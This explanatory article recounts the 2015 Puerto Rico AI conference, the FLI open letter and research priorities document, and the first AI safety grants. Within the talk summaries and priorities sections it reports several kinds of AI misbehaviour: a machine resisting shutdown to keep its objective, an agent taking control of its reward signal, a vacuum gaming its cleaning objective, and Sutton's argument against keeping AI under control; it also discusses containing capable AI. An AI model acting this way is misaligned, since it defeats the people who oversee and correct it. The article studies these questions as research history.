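# The 2015 Puerto Rico AI conference, its research priorities letter and the first AI safety grants

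## What were the conference, the letter and the grants, and which two groups did they involve?

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit organisation in Boston, held a private conference on artificial intelligence (AI) in San Juan, Puerto Rico, called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". The 79 participants (the figure given in the institute's *2015 Annual Report*) included AI researchers from universities and companies, economists, lawyers, and a small group of people who studied the dangers of machines more capable than humans. The institute then published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial, along with a longer document of research priorities. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, who had attended the conference, gave 10 million dollars for this research. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, added a smaller sum.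 In July 2015 the institute announced the 37 teams that would share the first grants.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 to 5 January 2015 | Conference in San Juan |
| January 2015 | The institute publishes the open letter and the priorities document |
| 15 January 2015 | Musk's donation becomes public |
| 22 January 2015 | The institute issues its call for proposals |
| 1 July 2015 | The institute names the 37 teams |
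| 1 September 2015 | The grant period starts |
| 14 October 2016 | The institute rounds up early results from the projects |
| April 2017 | Open Philanthropy gives its view of the grants, after reading some first-year reports |
| 20 December 2017 | The institute opens a second round |
| 25 July 2018 | Ten projects win second-round grants |

The letter helped to bring in Elon Musk's $10M donation. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quoted his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Musk said he agreed with them and was donating for that reason. The Future of Life Institute then moved fast, giving researchers 38 days between the call and the deadline for a first proposal (*Grants Timeline*, 2015).

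Results took longer. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI September, 2016 Newsletter* (2016) reported 45 scientific publications, and the institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) reported 43 peer-reviewed papers. Either figure is respectable for the time, but neither shows whether anyone changed what they worked on. Conn (2018) reported in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* that the second round of grants used another 2 million dollars of Musk's original pledge.

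### Machine learning researchers at the end of 2014

Many of the AI researchers involved built learning systems, which get their behaviour largely from data or experience, whereas older kinds of programs follow rules that a person wrote. To build a spam filter, for example, a programmer could write a few hundred rules, such as one that blocks every message containing the word "lottery". Or she could collect fifty thousand messages that users have already sorted into spam and not spam, and run a procedure that adjusts the filter's internal numbers until its sorting mostly agrees with theirs. The second filter may well work better, but it sorts messages using thousands of numbers that nobody wrote.

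Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x and outputs f(Wx + b), where W and b are adjustable numbers and f is a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output of one layer is the input of the next. In a network that labels photographs, the first layers typically come to respond to edges, later ones to shapes such as ears or wheels, and the last one produces a score for "cat". Training compares that score with the right answer and adjusts W and b slightly to reduce the error, repeating this for a great many pictures.

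By the end of 2014 this was working very well. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, listed image and speech recognition, robot perception and movement, and self-driving vehicles as areas where progress had gone from very slow to rapid, and he gave deep learning and other statistical methods much of the credit. His essay is short and has no figures, and he was a director of a risk institute, not a machine learning researcher. But company spending also suggested progress. In January 2014 Google had bought DeepMind, an AI company whose three founders all came to San Juan, and the participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* describe the purchase as Google's largest European acquisition up to then.

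DeepMind's best-known early work used reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For example, a program learning to play a video game might receive only the picture on the screen and the score. At first it presses buttons at random. Whenever the score goes up, the training procedure makes the preceding button presses a little more likely in similar situations. In the usual formulation, the procedure looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, ten points three steps from now count as 7.29 points now. Somebody has to choose the reward, and the method optimises whatever reward they choose.

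Learning systems were also known to be vulnerable to distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. A network that learned to spot pedestrians from photographs of sunny streets may miss them in snow, possibly while reporting high confidence. In one common version, covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for each input stays the same. For example, a person in snow is still a person, but the training set had hardly any snow. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes a robust system as one that would either keep performing well in the new situation or detect that it should stop relying on its existing models.

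According to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), the call for proposals, the AI field had until then seen its job as making AI effective and had focused on techniques that were "neutral with respect to purpose". On this view, a researcher who found a better way to train networks had done the job whether the networks were later used to find tumours or to place advertisements. The institute had an interest in drawing a sharp contrast with its own program, which it presented as a "significant expansion" of the field.

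Still, Thomas Dietterich, one of the founders of machine learning and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), gave a similar history in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. In his account, early AI dealt with worlds where everything was known, such as chess, and from the 1980s researchers used probability to handle uncertainty that designers had foreseen. He said his grant would launch work on situations that designers had not anticipated at all. He was speaking as a grant winner in a press release, so his account warrants some caution. The field had also not completely ignored the long term. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell had already chaired an AAAI panel on long-term AI futures, and the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists both on the organising committee.

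### AI risk thinkers at the end of 2014

The other group was much smaller and worked mostly at three institutes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was in Berkeley, California. The Oxford Martin School set up the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, according to the school's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015). The institute's founding director, Nick Bostrom, was a professor of philosophy. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at Cambridge, studied threats to humanity's survival, including AI.

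A central problem for the risk thinkers was value alignment, which means making an AI system's objectives match those of the people it serves. For example, an office assistant program told to minimise missed appointments could do so perfectly by declining every invitation. The program would be working as designed, but its objective left out most of what its owner cared about. The owner would notice within a day and fix it, but they worried about a system so capable that people could no longer correct it.

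No such system existed, so nobody could run experiments on one. The risk thinkers turned to philosophy, decision theory and logic instead. Decision theory studies which choice is best given what the chooser believes and values. The standard method is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add these up for each action, and take the action with the highest total. This method is awkward to apply to an advanced machine. According to his biography in the Future of Life Institute list, Stuart Armstrong at the Future of Humanity Institute looked for decision procedures that work for an agent ignorant of its own utility function, meaning that it doesn't know for certain what it is supposed to value.

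At MIRI, Benja Fallenstein worked on self-reference, specifically how an AI could reason about future versions of itself. Suppose a machine will build its successor only if it can prove that the successor will act safely, and the successor acts on whatever it can prove. The first machine then needs some guarantee that statements provable in the successor's system are true. But Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent system of ordinary arithmetic cannot prove in general that the statements it proves are true. So a machine that reasons only by proof has trouble showing that even an exact copy of itself is safe. Fallenstein also studied logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical facts. Whether some enormous number is prime follows from the rules of arithmetic, so ordinary probability theory allows only a probability of 0 or 1, but a machine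 that has not finished the calculation needs a probability in between.

Some of the work was empirical. Katja Grace, also at MIRI, collected evidence on how fast algorithms improve and on past cases of abrupt change. But the typical output was theorems and arguments, rather than the data sets and error rates a machine learning researcher would have expected.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who won one of the 2015 grants at the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, wrote in his project summary that he did not expect superintelligent systems to have the same architectures as those of the day. That view was a reason to prefer general theory, since a careful study of current neural networks might be worthless later, while a theorem about all rational agents would still apply to whatever people eventually built. Machine learning researchers could reply that a theory of agents nobody knows how to build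 is very hard to check, and that even a correct theory might not describe the systems that get built. Both positions were reasonable in 2014, and which one researchers held largely determined whether they thought studying learning systems would help with safety.

One technique, inverse reinforcement learning, was relevant to both groups. It infers what an agent wants by looking for a reward that would explain its behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. If a taxi driver regularly takes a longer road that avoids the city centre at rush hour, a program can infer that she cares more about time than about distance. The inference is never certain, because a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, so the program needs further assumptions to pick a sensible answer. Machine learning researchers could treat this as a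 technical problem with data and algorithms, while to risk thinkers it suggested a way to achieve value alignment without anyone having to write human values down.

A few people were hard to place in either group. Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on theoretical models of superintelligent machines and then co-founded DeepMind. Daniel Dewey worked at Google before becoming a research fellow on machine superintelligence at Oxford. Nicholas Hay, a doctoral student of Stuart Russell at Berkeley, worked on how a system should decide what to compute next and had a long-standing interest in systems that learn to share human values. The Future of Humanity Institute still listed "AI researchers from academia and industry" and "AI safety researchers" as separate kinds of guest when it reported on the conference.

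### Why the meeting happened then

The conference's host, the Future of Life Institute, was only months old. Its *Our history* dates the founding to May 2014, with a launch event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The five founders were Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT; Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist; Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype; Viktoriya Krakovna, then a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, who did research in developmental psychology. Krakovna's field was the closest to machine learning. Tallinn had also founded CSER, as CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) mentions, and he paid for the Puerto Rico conference. So the invitation came from people closer to the risk thinkers than to the AI researchers, although by January 2015 the institute's scientific advisory board included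 the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Francesca Rossi.

Meanwhile AI risk had become a public subject. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2014) made a book-length academic case that a machine far more capable than humans might pursue goals that humans do not share, and that they might get no second chance to correct it. Famous people gave blunter warnings. In October 2014 Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon", and socalTECH's *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies* (2015) repeated the remark. Android Authority's *$7 million in grants awarded to projects that will stop an AI* (2015) quotes his claim that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, along with the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that full AI "could spell the end" of humanity.

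It is hard to establish how much any of this caused the meeting. The institute cited the warnings of Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates when it announced the grants that July. Ó hÉigeartaigh answered his own question, "why now?", by pointing to technical progress, which had made effects on society that once seemed distant look pressing. Probably both mattered. The warnings concerned machines that, by Ó hÉigeartaigh's account, most experts thought were at least decades away, while the progress was in recognising pictures and speech. The risk thinkers had the public's attention but little experience of building such systems. The reverse was true of machine learning researchers, and newspaper coverage did not help them. A typical headline was *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2015).

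*Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people interested in AI risk, described the conference as a sign of "AI risk concerns going mainstream". In one sense they plainly were, but signing a letter takes a researcher only a few minutes, and even a grant need not change much. The call for proposals favoured research aimed at far more capable AI, and it accepted work that dealt with advanced systems directly "or" with near-term problems that might be first steps towards them. Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, repeated that wording. Under this rule, a logician at MIRI and a statistician at a university could both win grants without reading each other's papers.

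These events may have brought the two groups together to work on learning systems, or only to make a shared statement. Evidence of shared work would be joint papers, risk thinkers running experiments on learning systems, or machine learning researchers choosing problems they would not otherwise have studied.

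## Who came to Puerto Rico in January 2015, and what did they discuss?

Nine of the eleven members of the conference's scientific organising committee worked in AI, including the three founders of DeepMind (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman) and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. The other two were the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the physicist Max Tegmark. Nobody on the committee worked at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute or CSER. This was probably sensible, because machine learning researchers were more likely to attend for Russell or Hassabis than for a philosopher. However, the Future of Life Institute credits CSER, along with Jaan Tallinn and itself, with providing funding and organisational support for the meeting.

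The institute admitted no journalists and kept the meeting quiet until it was over. Under what it called Chatham House Rules, nobody could share a talk or statement without the speaker's permission. The usual Chatham House Rule is looser and lets people repeat what they heard as long as they don't reveal who said it. The institute's stated purpose was "candid and constructive discussions". Musk had compared AI to summoning a demon less than three months earlier, so a Google researcher who expressed some worry in front of a reporter could expect press coverage.

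Most speakers later posted their talks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015). The program links to slides for 13 of the 17 talks, all except those by Hassabis, Musk and the lawyers Ryan Calo and David Vladeck.

### The participants

The official list has 77 biographies, while the group photograph names 79 people, the same number as the attendance figure in the institute's annual report. Seven people in the photograph, including the writer Sam Harris, have no biography, and five people with biographies, including the neuroscientist Christof Koch, are not in the photograph. The two sources give 84 names in total.

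The table below groups the 77 people on the Future of Life Institute list by the main current work in their biographies. The machine learning group includes researchers at DeepMind and Vicarious, a company that built learning systems inspired by the brain. The AI risk group consists of people at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute or CSER. The conference's local organisers have their own row.

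| Group | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 13 | Agüera y Arcas, Dietterich, George, Hassabis, Legg, Mitchell, Orseau, Osborne, Russell, Steinhardt, Sutskever, Sutton, Weller |
| Other AI, computer science and cognitive science | 13 | Bach, Boden, Chang, Christiano, Evans, Hay, Hibbard, Jacobstein, Parkes, Poggio, Rossi, Selman, Shanahan |
| AI risk | 12 | Armstrong, Bostrom, Dewey, Fallenstein, Grace, Muehlhauser, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Price, Sandberg, Soares, Tilli, Yudkowsky |
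| Industry (founders and staff outside AI research) | 10 | Choi, Crossan, Legassick, Masiello, Musk, Phoenix, Putman, Reilly, Suleyman, Vassar |
| Local organisers | 6 | Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark, Krakovna, Kramár, Mallah, Tegmark |
| Economics | 5 | Agrawal, Brynjolfsson, Hanson, Manyika, McAfee |
| Funders and investors | 5 | Chandaria, Lempel, Nosek, Tallinn, VanDevender |
| Ethics and moral psychology | 5 | Greene, Moor, Ord, Roff, Wallach |
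| Law | 3 | Calo, Vladeck, Walker |
| Other | 5 | Anders, Koch, Soljačić, Vinge, Wissner-Gross |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Robin Hanson was an economist but also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, Michael Vassar had run MIRI under its earlier name, and Paul Christiano was a doctoral student in theoretical computer science who already had his own proposals for controlling advanced AI. Moving all three to the AI risk group would raise its total to 15. Either way, the risk thinkers were a large minority at a meeting whose stated purpose was to gather "the world's leading AI builders".

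Deep learning had few representatives, but they were important. Ilya Sutskever, a Google research scientist who had done his doctorate under Geoffrey Hinton, attended, as did all three DeepMind founders. Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the three best-known senior figures in deep learning, do not appear on the list or in the photograph. Norvig and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz don't either, although both served on the committee. Each record misses a few people, so this is good evidence, but not quite proof, that these five were absent.

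### Saturday: Russell, Sutton and the economists

The formal program had five three-hour sessions between Saturday morning and Monday noon. A typical session had a few 20-minute talks and then a panel. On Saturday and Sunday, the organisers left more than two hours after lunch for "free play" and breakout sessions on the beach.

| Session | Speakers | Panellists named in the program |
|---|---|---|
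| Saturday morning: overview | Calo, Brynjolfsson, Sutton, Russell | None |
| Saturday afternoon: economics | McAfee, Manyika, Osborne | Agrawal, Brynjolfsson, Hanson, Phoenix |
| Sunday morning: human-level AI, how and when | Hassabis, George, Mitchell | Bach, Rossi, Mallah, Sutton |
| Sunday afternoon: intelligence explosion | Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn, Musk | Legg, Shanahan, Vinge, Yudkowsky |
| Monday morning: law and ethics | Greene, Roff, Vladeck | Calo, Dietterich, Walker |

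The sharpest disagreement in the posted slides is between two of the Saturday morning speakers. Russell, in *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, warned that the AI community "may be running blindfolded towards the biggest event in human history". He argued that a machine could do harm without malice if it made decisions competently but had the wrong objective. If an objective leaves out something people value, the best plan under that objective often pushes the missing thing to an extreme. Suppose a machine divides 100 units of water between a factory and a village, and its objective counts only the factory's output. If every extra unit raises output a little, the best plan gives the factory 100 units and the village 0, even if the person who wrote the objective had nothing against the village.

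Russell then turned to instrumental goals, which are goals that help with almost any other goal. A machine is more likely to achieve its objective if it keeps existing, keeps that objective unchanged and acquires more computing power and money. So even a machine that only has to calculate digits of pi would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. This reasoning applies to a very capable optimiser, which nobody had built, and Russell accepted that few AI researchers thought superintelligence was imminent. But he pointed out that on 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This example shows only that experts can be badly wrong about timing, not how often they are.

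His main technical proposal was to extend inverse reinforcement learning. In the cooperative version, a human and a machine are players in the same game. The designers look for a reward function whose Nash equilibria (situations where neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy) give the human the highest payoff. The machine starts with a broad range of guesses about what the human wants, and risk aversion makes it explore cautiously. For example, a household robot might assign a 95% chance that a pile of old newspapers is rubbish, so that clearing it is worth 1, and a 5% chance that the owner treasures it, so that clearing it is worth −100. Throwing the pile out has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05, so the robot does better to leave it alone or ask.

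Russell conceded that people are irrational and that their values differ. But he said that a machine could learn from the vast evidence about human behaviour, and that even machines far less intelligent than humans would need value alignment if they worked among people. This gave machine learning researchers a reason to work on the problem, whatever they believed about superintelligence. He made much the same case in public later that year. Krakovna (2015), in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, reported a lecture with the same title at CSER.

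Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, one of the main figures in reinforcement learning, also expected human-level AI. In *Creating Human-level AI*, he put the chance at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, with a 10% chance that it would never arrive, and called these educated guesses. He thought AI researchers had repeatedly expected human ideas to matter most in chess, Go, language and vision, and had then found that large-scale search or large amounts of data mattered more. He extended the trend in playing strength and projected that a computer would be world champion at Go in 2025. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017.

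But Sutton rejected the aim of keeping AI under control. He called it "the enslavement problem" and told the audience that "many here are trying to make slavery work". He argued that superintelligent slaves would become superintelligent adversaries. He wanted people to share power with AIs through legal, political and social arrangements, as they do with each other, and to accept that conventional humans would become less important.

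Sutton and Russell were partly talking about different machines. Sutton defined a slave as someone who works for another against their will. If Russell's method succeeded, the machine would want what the people it served wanted, so it would not be working against its will. Sutton's objection has more force if alignment fails, or if capable agents inevitably develop goals of their own. Russell would presumably answer that a machine with its own goals and more ability than its makers has little need to share power with them. Both men worked on learning systems, so this was not a split between AI researchers and risk thinkers.

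That afternoon's session on economics dealt with a nearer-term problem, described in the program as how to collect AI's "economic bounty" while limiting harm to the labour market. Osborne and Frey, in *The Future of Employment*, pointed to software that was already doing legal document review, which junior lawyers used to bill for. The two had become known for a 2013 paper that, according to Exeter College, Oxford, used machine learning to estimate that 47% of US jobs were at risk of automation. That is an estimate of which jobs machines could do, and employers may have many reasons to keep people in those jobs.

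### Sunday: when human-level AI might arrive, and what might follow

Two of the three speakers on Sunday morning posted slides, and neither thought that bigger neural networks alone would be enough. In *Working towards human-level intelligence*, Dileep George of Vicarious complained that many modern methods needed enormous numbers of examples and produced black boxes. He preferred to borrow structure from the neocortex, the outer part of the mammalian brain. He reported that his company's system could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted-letter tests that websites use to keep out bots, after fewer than 1,000 training examples. He saw "no way" of solving the fundamental research problems within five years, a small possibility within five to ten, and a better than even chance within ten to twenty.

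George also gave a reason to doubt a runaway intelligence explosion, which The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes as a speculative event in which an AI gains the ability to improve itself. He objected that a machine can't get more information out of data by going over it again. He cited the data processing inequality, I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), which means that if a machine works out Z from data Y alone, Z contains no more information about the world X than Y did. He asked how long a superhuman AI that knew nothing of gravity or the earth's orbit would need to discover that a year has 365 days, since it would have to wait for the earth to move.

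This limits how fast a machine can learn new facts, but it limits skill much less. The rules of backgammon contain everything a program needs to play well, and the program Sutton mentioned in his talk became strong by playing against itself, with no new information about the outside world. Similarly, a machine could get a lot more out of the data people already have. George's argument makes the fastest versions of an explosion less likely in fields such as biology, where experiments take time, but it doesn't rule out a dangerous one.

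Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to raise a computer over many years, much as people raise a child. In *Raising a Computer*, he described NELL, a program that had been reading the web around the clock since January 2010. It had collected 90 million candidate beliefs, and people corrected it about 2.4 times a month for each type of fact. It also learned rules, such as that an athlete plays the sport his or her team plays, which had a weight of 0.93. Mitchell acknowledged that NELL lacked goals, a sense of time and a deep understanding of single sentences, among other things. His slides don't mention risk. Hassabis, the only speaker in this session who ran a large deep learning laboratory, posted no slides.

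The risk thinkers had most of their stage time in the afternoon session, titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". Bostrom, in *The Road Ahead*, showed surveys of when several groups expected human-level machine intelligence. The combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The 2040 date matches Sutton's guess, so a leading risk thinker and a leading machine learning researcher roughly agreed on the timing, though they disagreed about what to do. Bostrom's list of research approaches was mostly theoretical. Under MIRI he listed 15 topics, such as logical priors and the Löbian obstacle (the problem of a machine trusting its own proofs), and under Russell only inverse reinforcement learning.

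Bart Selman of Cornell spoke in the same session about what AI researchers could agree to do. In *Intelligence Explosion*, he compared the situation with the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists accepted limits on recombinant DNA experiments. Those experiments posed an immediate risk to the people doing them, and physical containment helped a great deal, but neither was true of AI. He thought researchers could agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but not to restrict the underlying technology, since face recognition already existed and self-driving cars needed autonomy. He preferred safeguards inside the systems, either provable limits on their behaviour or separate AI modules that would watch a running system. He called this "Friendly AI by design" and credited Russell. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who was on that afternoon's panel, had founded the research known as "Friendly AI".

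### Monday: law and ethics

The last session began with a problem about self-driving cars. The organisers wrote in the program that if these cars halved the 32,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers would get 16,000 lawsuits rather than thanks. The organisers also asked who should be liable for autonomous systems and what rules should apply to military ones.

The talk most directly relevant to Russell's proposal was *Human Morality Features and Bugs*, by the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene. Greene described moral intuitions as fast mental processes that help selfish individuals cooperate but sometimes go wrong. In one experiment, 31% of people approved of pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, but 63% approved when a switch did the same thing, even though the number of deaths was identical. A machine that learned values from people's judgements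 would presumably learn this inconsistency too. Greene saw no easy solution, because a designer who trusts people's intuitions also accepts their errors, while rejecting those intuitions makes people unhappy. So even if a machine inferred human values correctly, its designers would still have to decide which of them it should act on.

### Did the meeting change anyone's mind?

Selman gave the most direct first-hand account of AI researchers changing their minds, though the change he described happened before the San Juan conference. At the AAAI panel that he and Horvitz chaired in 2008 and 2009, the general feeling was that AI needed careful study but no urgent action, and that warnings from outside the field were too alarmist. Five years later he saw a change "among a good fraction of AI researchers", which he attributed mainly to machines finally starting to see and hear. Researchers had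 designed many planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that this perceptual input would be available, and now it was. He cited no survey to support the "good fraction", and said there was still no consensus on what to do.

Bostrom's list of what still needed to be done included collaboration between AI developers and safety researchers to build "mutual understanding and trust".

George (2016) later wrote that his company had contributed to the open letter and the research document, and he warned readers not to let media hype obscure what human-level AI could do for humanity. This is consistent with his talk in San Juan, and the conference seems not to have changed his opinions.

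The guest list is another reason to doubt that the meeting changed people's minds. Several of the AI researchers had been thinking about these questions for years. Legg had written his thesis on superintelligent machines, Shanahan had just finished his book *The Technological Singularity*, and Russell arrived with a worked-out research proposal. Their agreement with the risk thinkers is therefore weak evidence that the meeting persuaded them. A change of mind by Mitchell, or by one of the prominent deep learning researchers who weren't there, would have been much stronger evidence.

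Speakers also normally write their slides before they talk to anyone, so the slides show fairly well what people thought when they arrived in Puerto Rico but reveal little about how the meeting changed their views. If Legg and Yudkowsky changed each other's views at all, they would have done so on the Sunday panel or on the beach, and the confidentiality rule covers both. The institute may well have been right that people would speak more freely under this rule, but the rule also left outsiders with little means of checking the institute's account of the meeting. The participants did sign one public text, the open letter, which was already circulating at the conference, according to a guest's note published by the Future of Humanity Institute (2015).

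## What did the open letter and the research priorities document ask for?

The open letter that came out of San Juan, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), makes one request, for more research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". The first two of its four paragraphs mostly describe good news, including successes in speech recognition, image classification and machine translation, and a cycle in which small improvements earn large sums and so attract more investment. The third states the requirement that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The last adds that researchers could start on concrete problems straight away.

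The open letter does not mention extinction, superintelligence or human-level AI. It also does not use the words "risk", "danger" or "safety", and the nearest thing to a warning is the phrase "potential pitfalls". It describes the benefits in more detail, including a possible end to disease and poverty. The signatories did not ask for a pause, regulation or a particular sum of money.

The requirement is complicated because "we" may want different things. If a hospital buys a program to plan shifts, its managers may want low overtime costs while the nurses want predictable weekends. The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats AI that serves several parties as a separate research problem and connects it with the law and ethics section of the priorities document.

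### Drafting and signatures

The institute published the letter on Sunday 11 January 2015, six days after the conference ended. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), posted the same day, reported over 70 signatories. The letter has no named author, but the institute lists Max Tegmark as the contact for it.

A note in the 23 January version of *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015) credits the first draft to Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Tegmark, with major input from János Kramár and Richard Mallah. The drafters also thanked 17 people by name for feedback, including Hassabis, Dietterich, Horvitz and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser. Because this version came twelve days after the letter, the earliest signatories may have read a slightly different text.

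Nearly 7,000 people had signed the letter by the time the AAAI's AI Magazine printed it in its winter 2015 issue. The Future of Life Institute's *Making a Difference* (2015) gives 8,600 for the end of the year, and the letter's web page now shows 11,251. Many signatories were not AI researchers. An editor's note in the magazine's printing, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), mentions filmmakers, students and health-care professionals. The Future of Life Institute (2016) checked email addresses, filtered out duplicates and had a team review the names. It called a signature "verified" only if it had contacted the person directly or found a public declaration.

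Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio signed the letter, although they do not appear in the records of the conference. Ilya Sutskever, the three DeepMind founders and Leslie Pack Kaelbling, founder of the Journal of Machine Learning Research, also signed. The institute put AI researchers at the top of its list of prominent signatories and placed Musk 37th, Bostrom 45th and Stephen Hawking 46th. Richard Sutton, who had objected in San Juan to keeping AI under control, is not on that list, but he may be among the thousands of other signatories.

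### Economics, law and ethics

The priorities document has about eight pages of text, divided into short-term and long-term research. Economics, law and ethics appear only in the short-term half, so the document discusses how to help people who lose their jobs to automation, but not who should own or govern a machine more capable than humans.

On economics, the research priorities document asked for forecasts of which jobs machines would take and when, and of how AI might disrupt markets such as insurance. It also asked for research on policies, including a basic income, and on what helps a population flourish when people don't need to work. It suggested that GDP per person might be a poor guide to an automated economy. For example, if a pupil replaces a tutor who charges $40 an hour with a free program that teaches equally well, measured output falls although the pupil has lost nothing.

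The legal questions started with liability for self-driving cars and drones. In ethics, the drafters asked how a car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain damage to property. If swerving causes 20,000 dollars of damage and avoids a 1 in 10,000 chance of an injury, programming the car to swerve implies that avoiding the injury is worth at least 200 million dollars, and somebody has to decide whether that figure is right. Other questions concerned privacy and autonomous weapons, such as whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough for a ban. Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* drew attention to the questions about weapons, the campaign's own subject.

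These pages are mostly a list of questions. The first policy question, for instance, is which policies are worth studying.

### Verification

The technical research falls under four headings, each with a short-term and a long-term part. Verification means proving that a system meets a formal requirement, or in the document's words, "Did I build the system right?" For example, an engineer might write down the requirement that a lift's doors never open between floors, then prove that no sequence of button presses can make the control program open them there.

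The drafters' main example of success was seL4, the core of an operating system, which has a mathematical proof that its code matches its specification. They hoped researchers could do something similar for AI systems made of separate modules, by combining a guarantee for each module into a guarantee for the whole. But designers often know only part of the environment an AI system will work in, so one solution is to prove that the system acts correctly given what it believes. Such a proof does not cover errors in those beliefs, such as when a car that brakes for every pedestrian it detects fails to detect one.

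In the long term, the drafters wanted to verify systems that modify or improve themselves, possibly many times. This raised the self-trust problem that Benja Fallenstein worked on at MIRI, and they did not know whether anyone could overcome it. They also asked for a theory to connect formal specifications with physical facts. For example, a greenhouse controller can provably keep its sensor reading above 5 degrees while the plants freeze, if the sensor is next to a heater.

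### Validity

Validity means making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements has no unwanted effects ("Did I build the right system?"). The research priorities document expresses a verification theorem in the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A system verified this way can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or if ψ is not what people want.

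"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" takes an example of a badly chosen requirement from Russell and Norvig's textbook. Someone asks a robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own container to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot's best plan is to clean up the dirt, dump it on the floor and clean it up again. If the room holds 100 grams of dirt, ten rounds count as a kilogram. The requirement should have been a clean floor. No proof will catch this kind of mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check the requirement against.

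The long-term part of the document is the broadest. One topic is the foundations of reasoning, including how an agent should make decisions when its behaviour is correlated with someone else's. The drafters cited work on program equilibrium, where the players in a game are programs that can read each other's code. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. An ordinary player does better by defecting whatever the other does. But if both players use a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, each gets 3 points. A player who switches to any other program gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

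Another topic is value alignment. The drafters thought it impractical to write down everything people care about, and pointed out that nobody could even turn a body of law into a utility function, since laws rely on people to interpret them sensibly. In reinforcement learning, a very capable agent may also find it easier to take control of its reward signal than to do the task the reward is supposed to measure. The drafters suggested inverse reinforcement learning as a possible solution, along with methods based on how humans acquire ethical values.

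### Security and control

Security means preventing unauthorised people from manipulating a system. If a thief can send false commands to a delivery drone, the drone has a security problem even if its program is correct and its objective is sensible. In the short term, the research priorities document called for fewer exploitable bugs, such as Heartbleed, a flaw that had recently exposed data on many web servers. It also identified uses for machine learning in detecting intrusions and analysing malicious software.

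For the long term, the drafters also considered a threat from the AI itself. If researchers have not solved validity and control, they may want to run a capable AI in a "container", such as a computer with no network connection that can only output chess moves. Containing a system with much broader uses could be far harder, and the drafters suggested that it might be better to design the AI and its container together.

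Control means that people can still intervene after a system starts running ("OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?"). The short-term example is a self-driving car that has to hand over control to its driver. If the driver is reading and needs eight seconds to understand the road, a warning two seconds before a junction comes too late. The drafters also wanted research on which decisions humans should make when they work in teams with machines.

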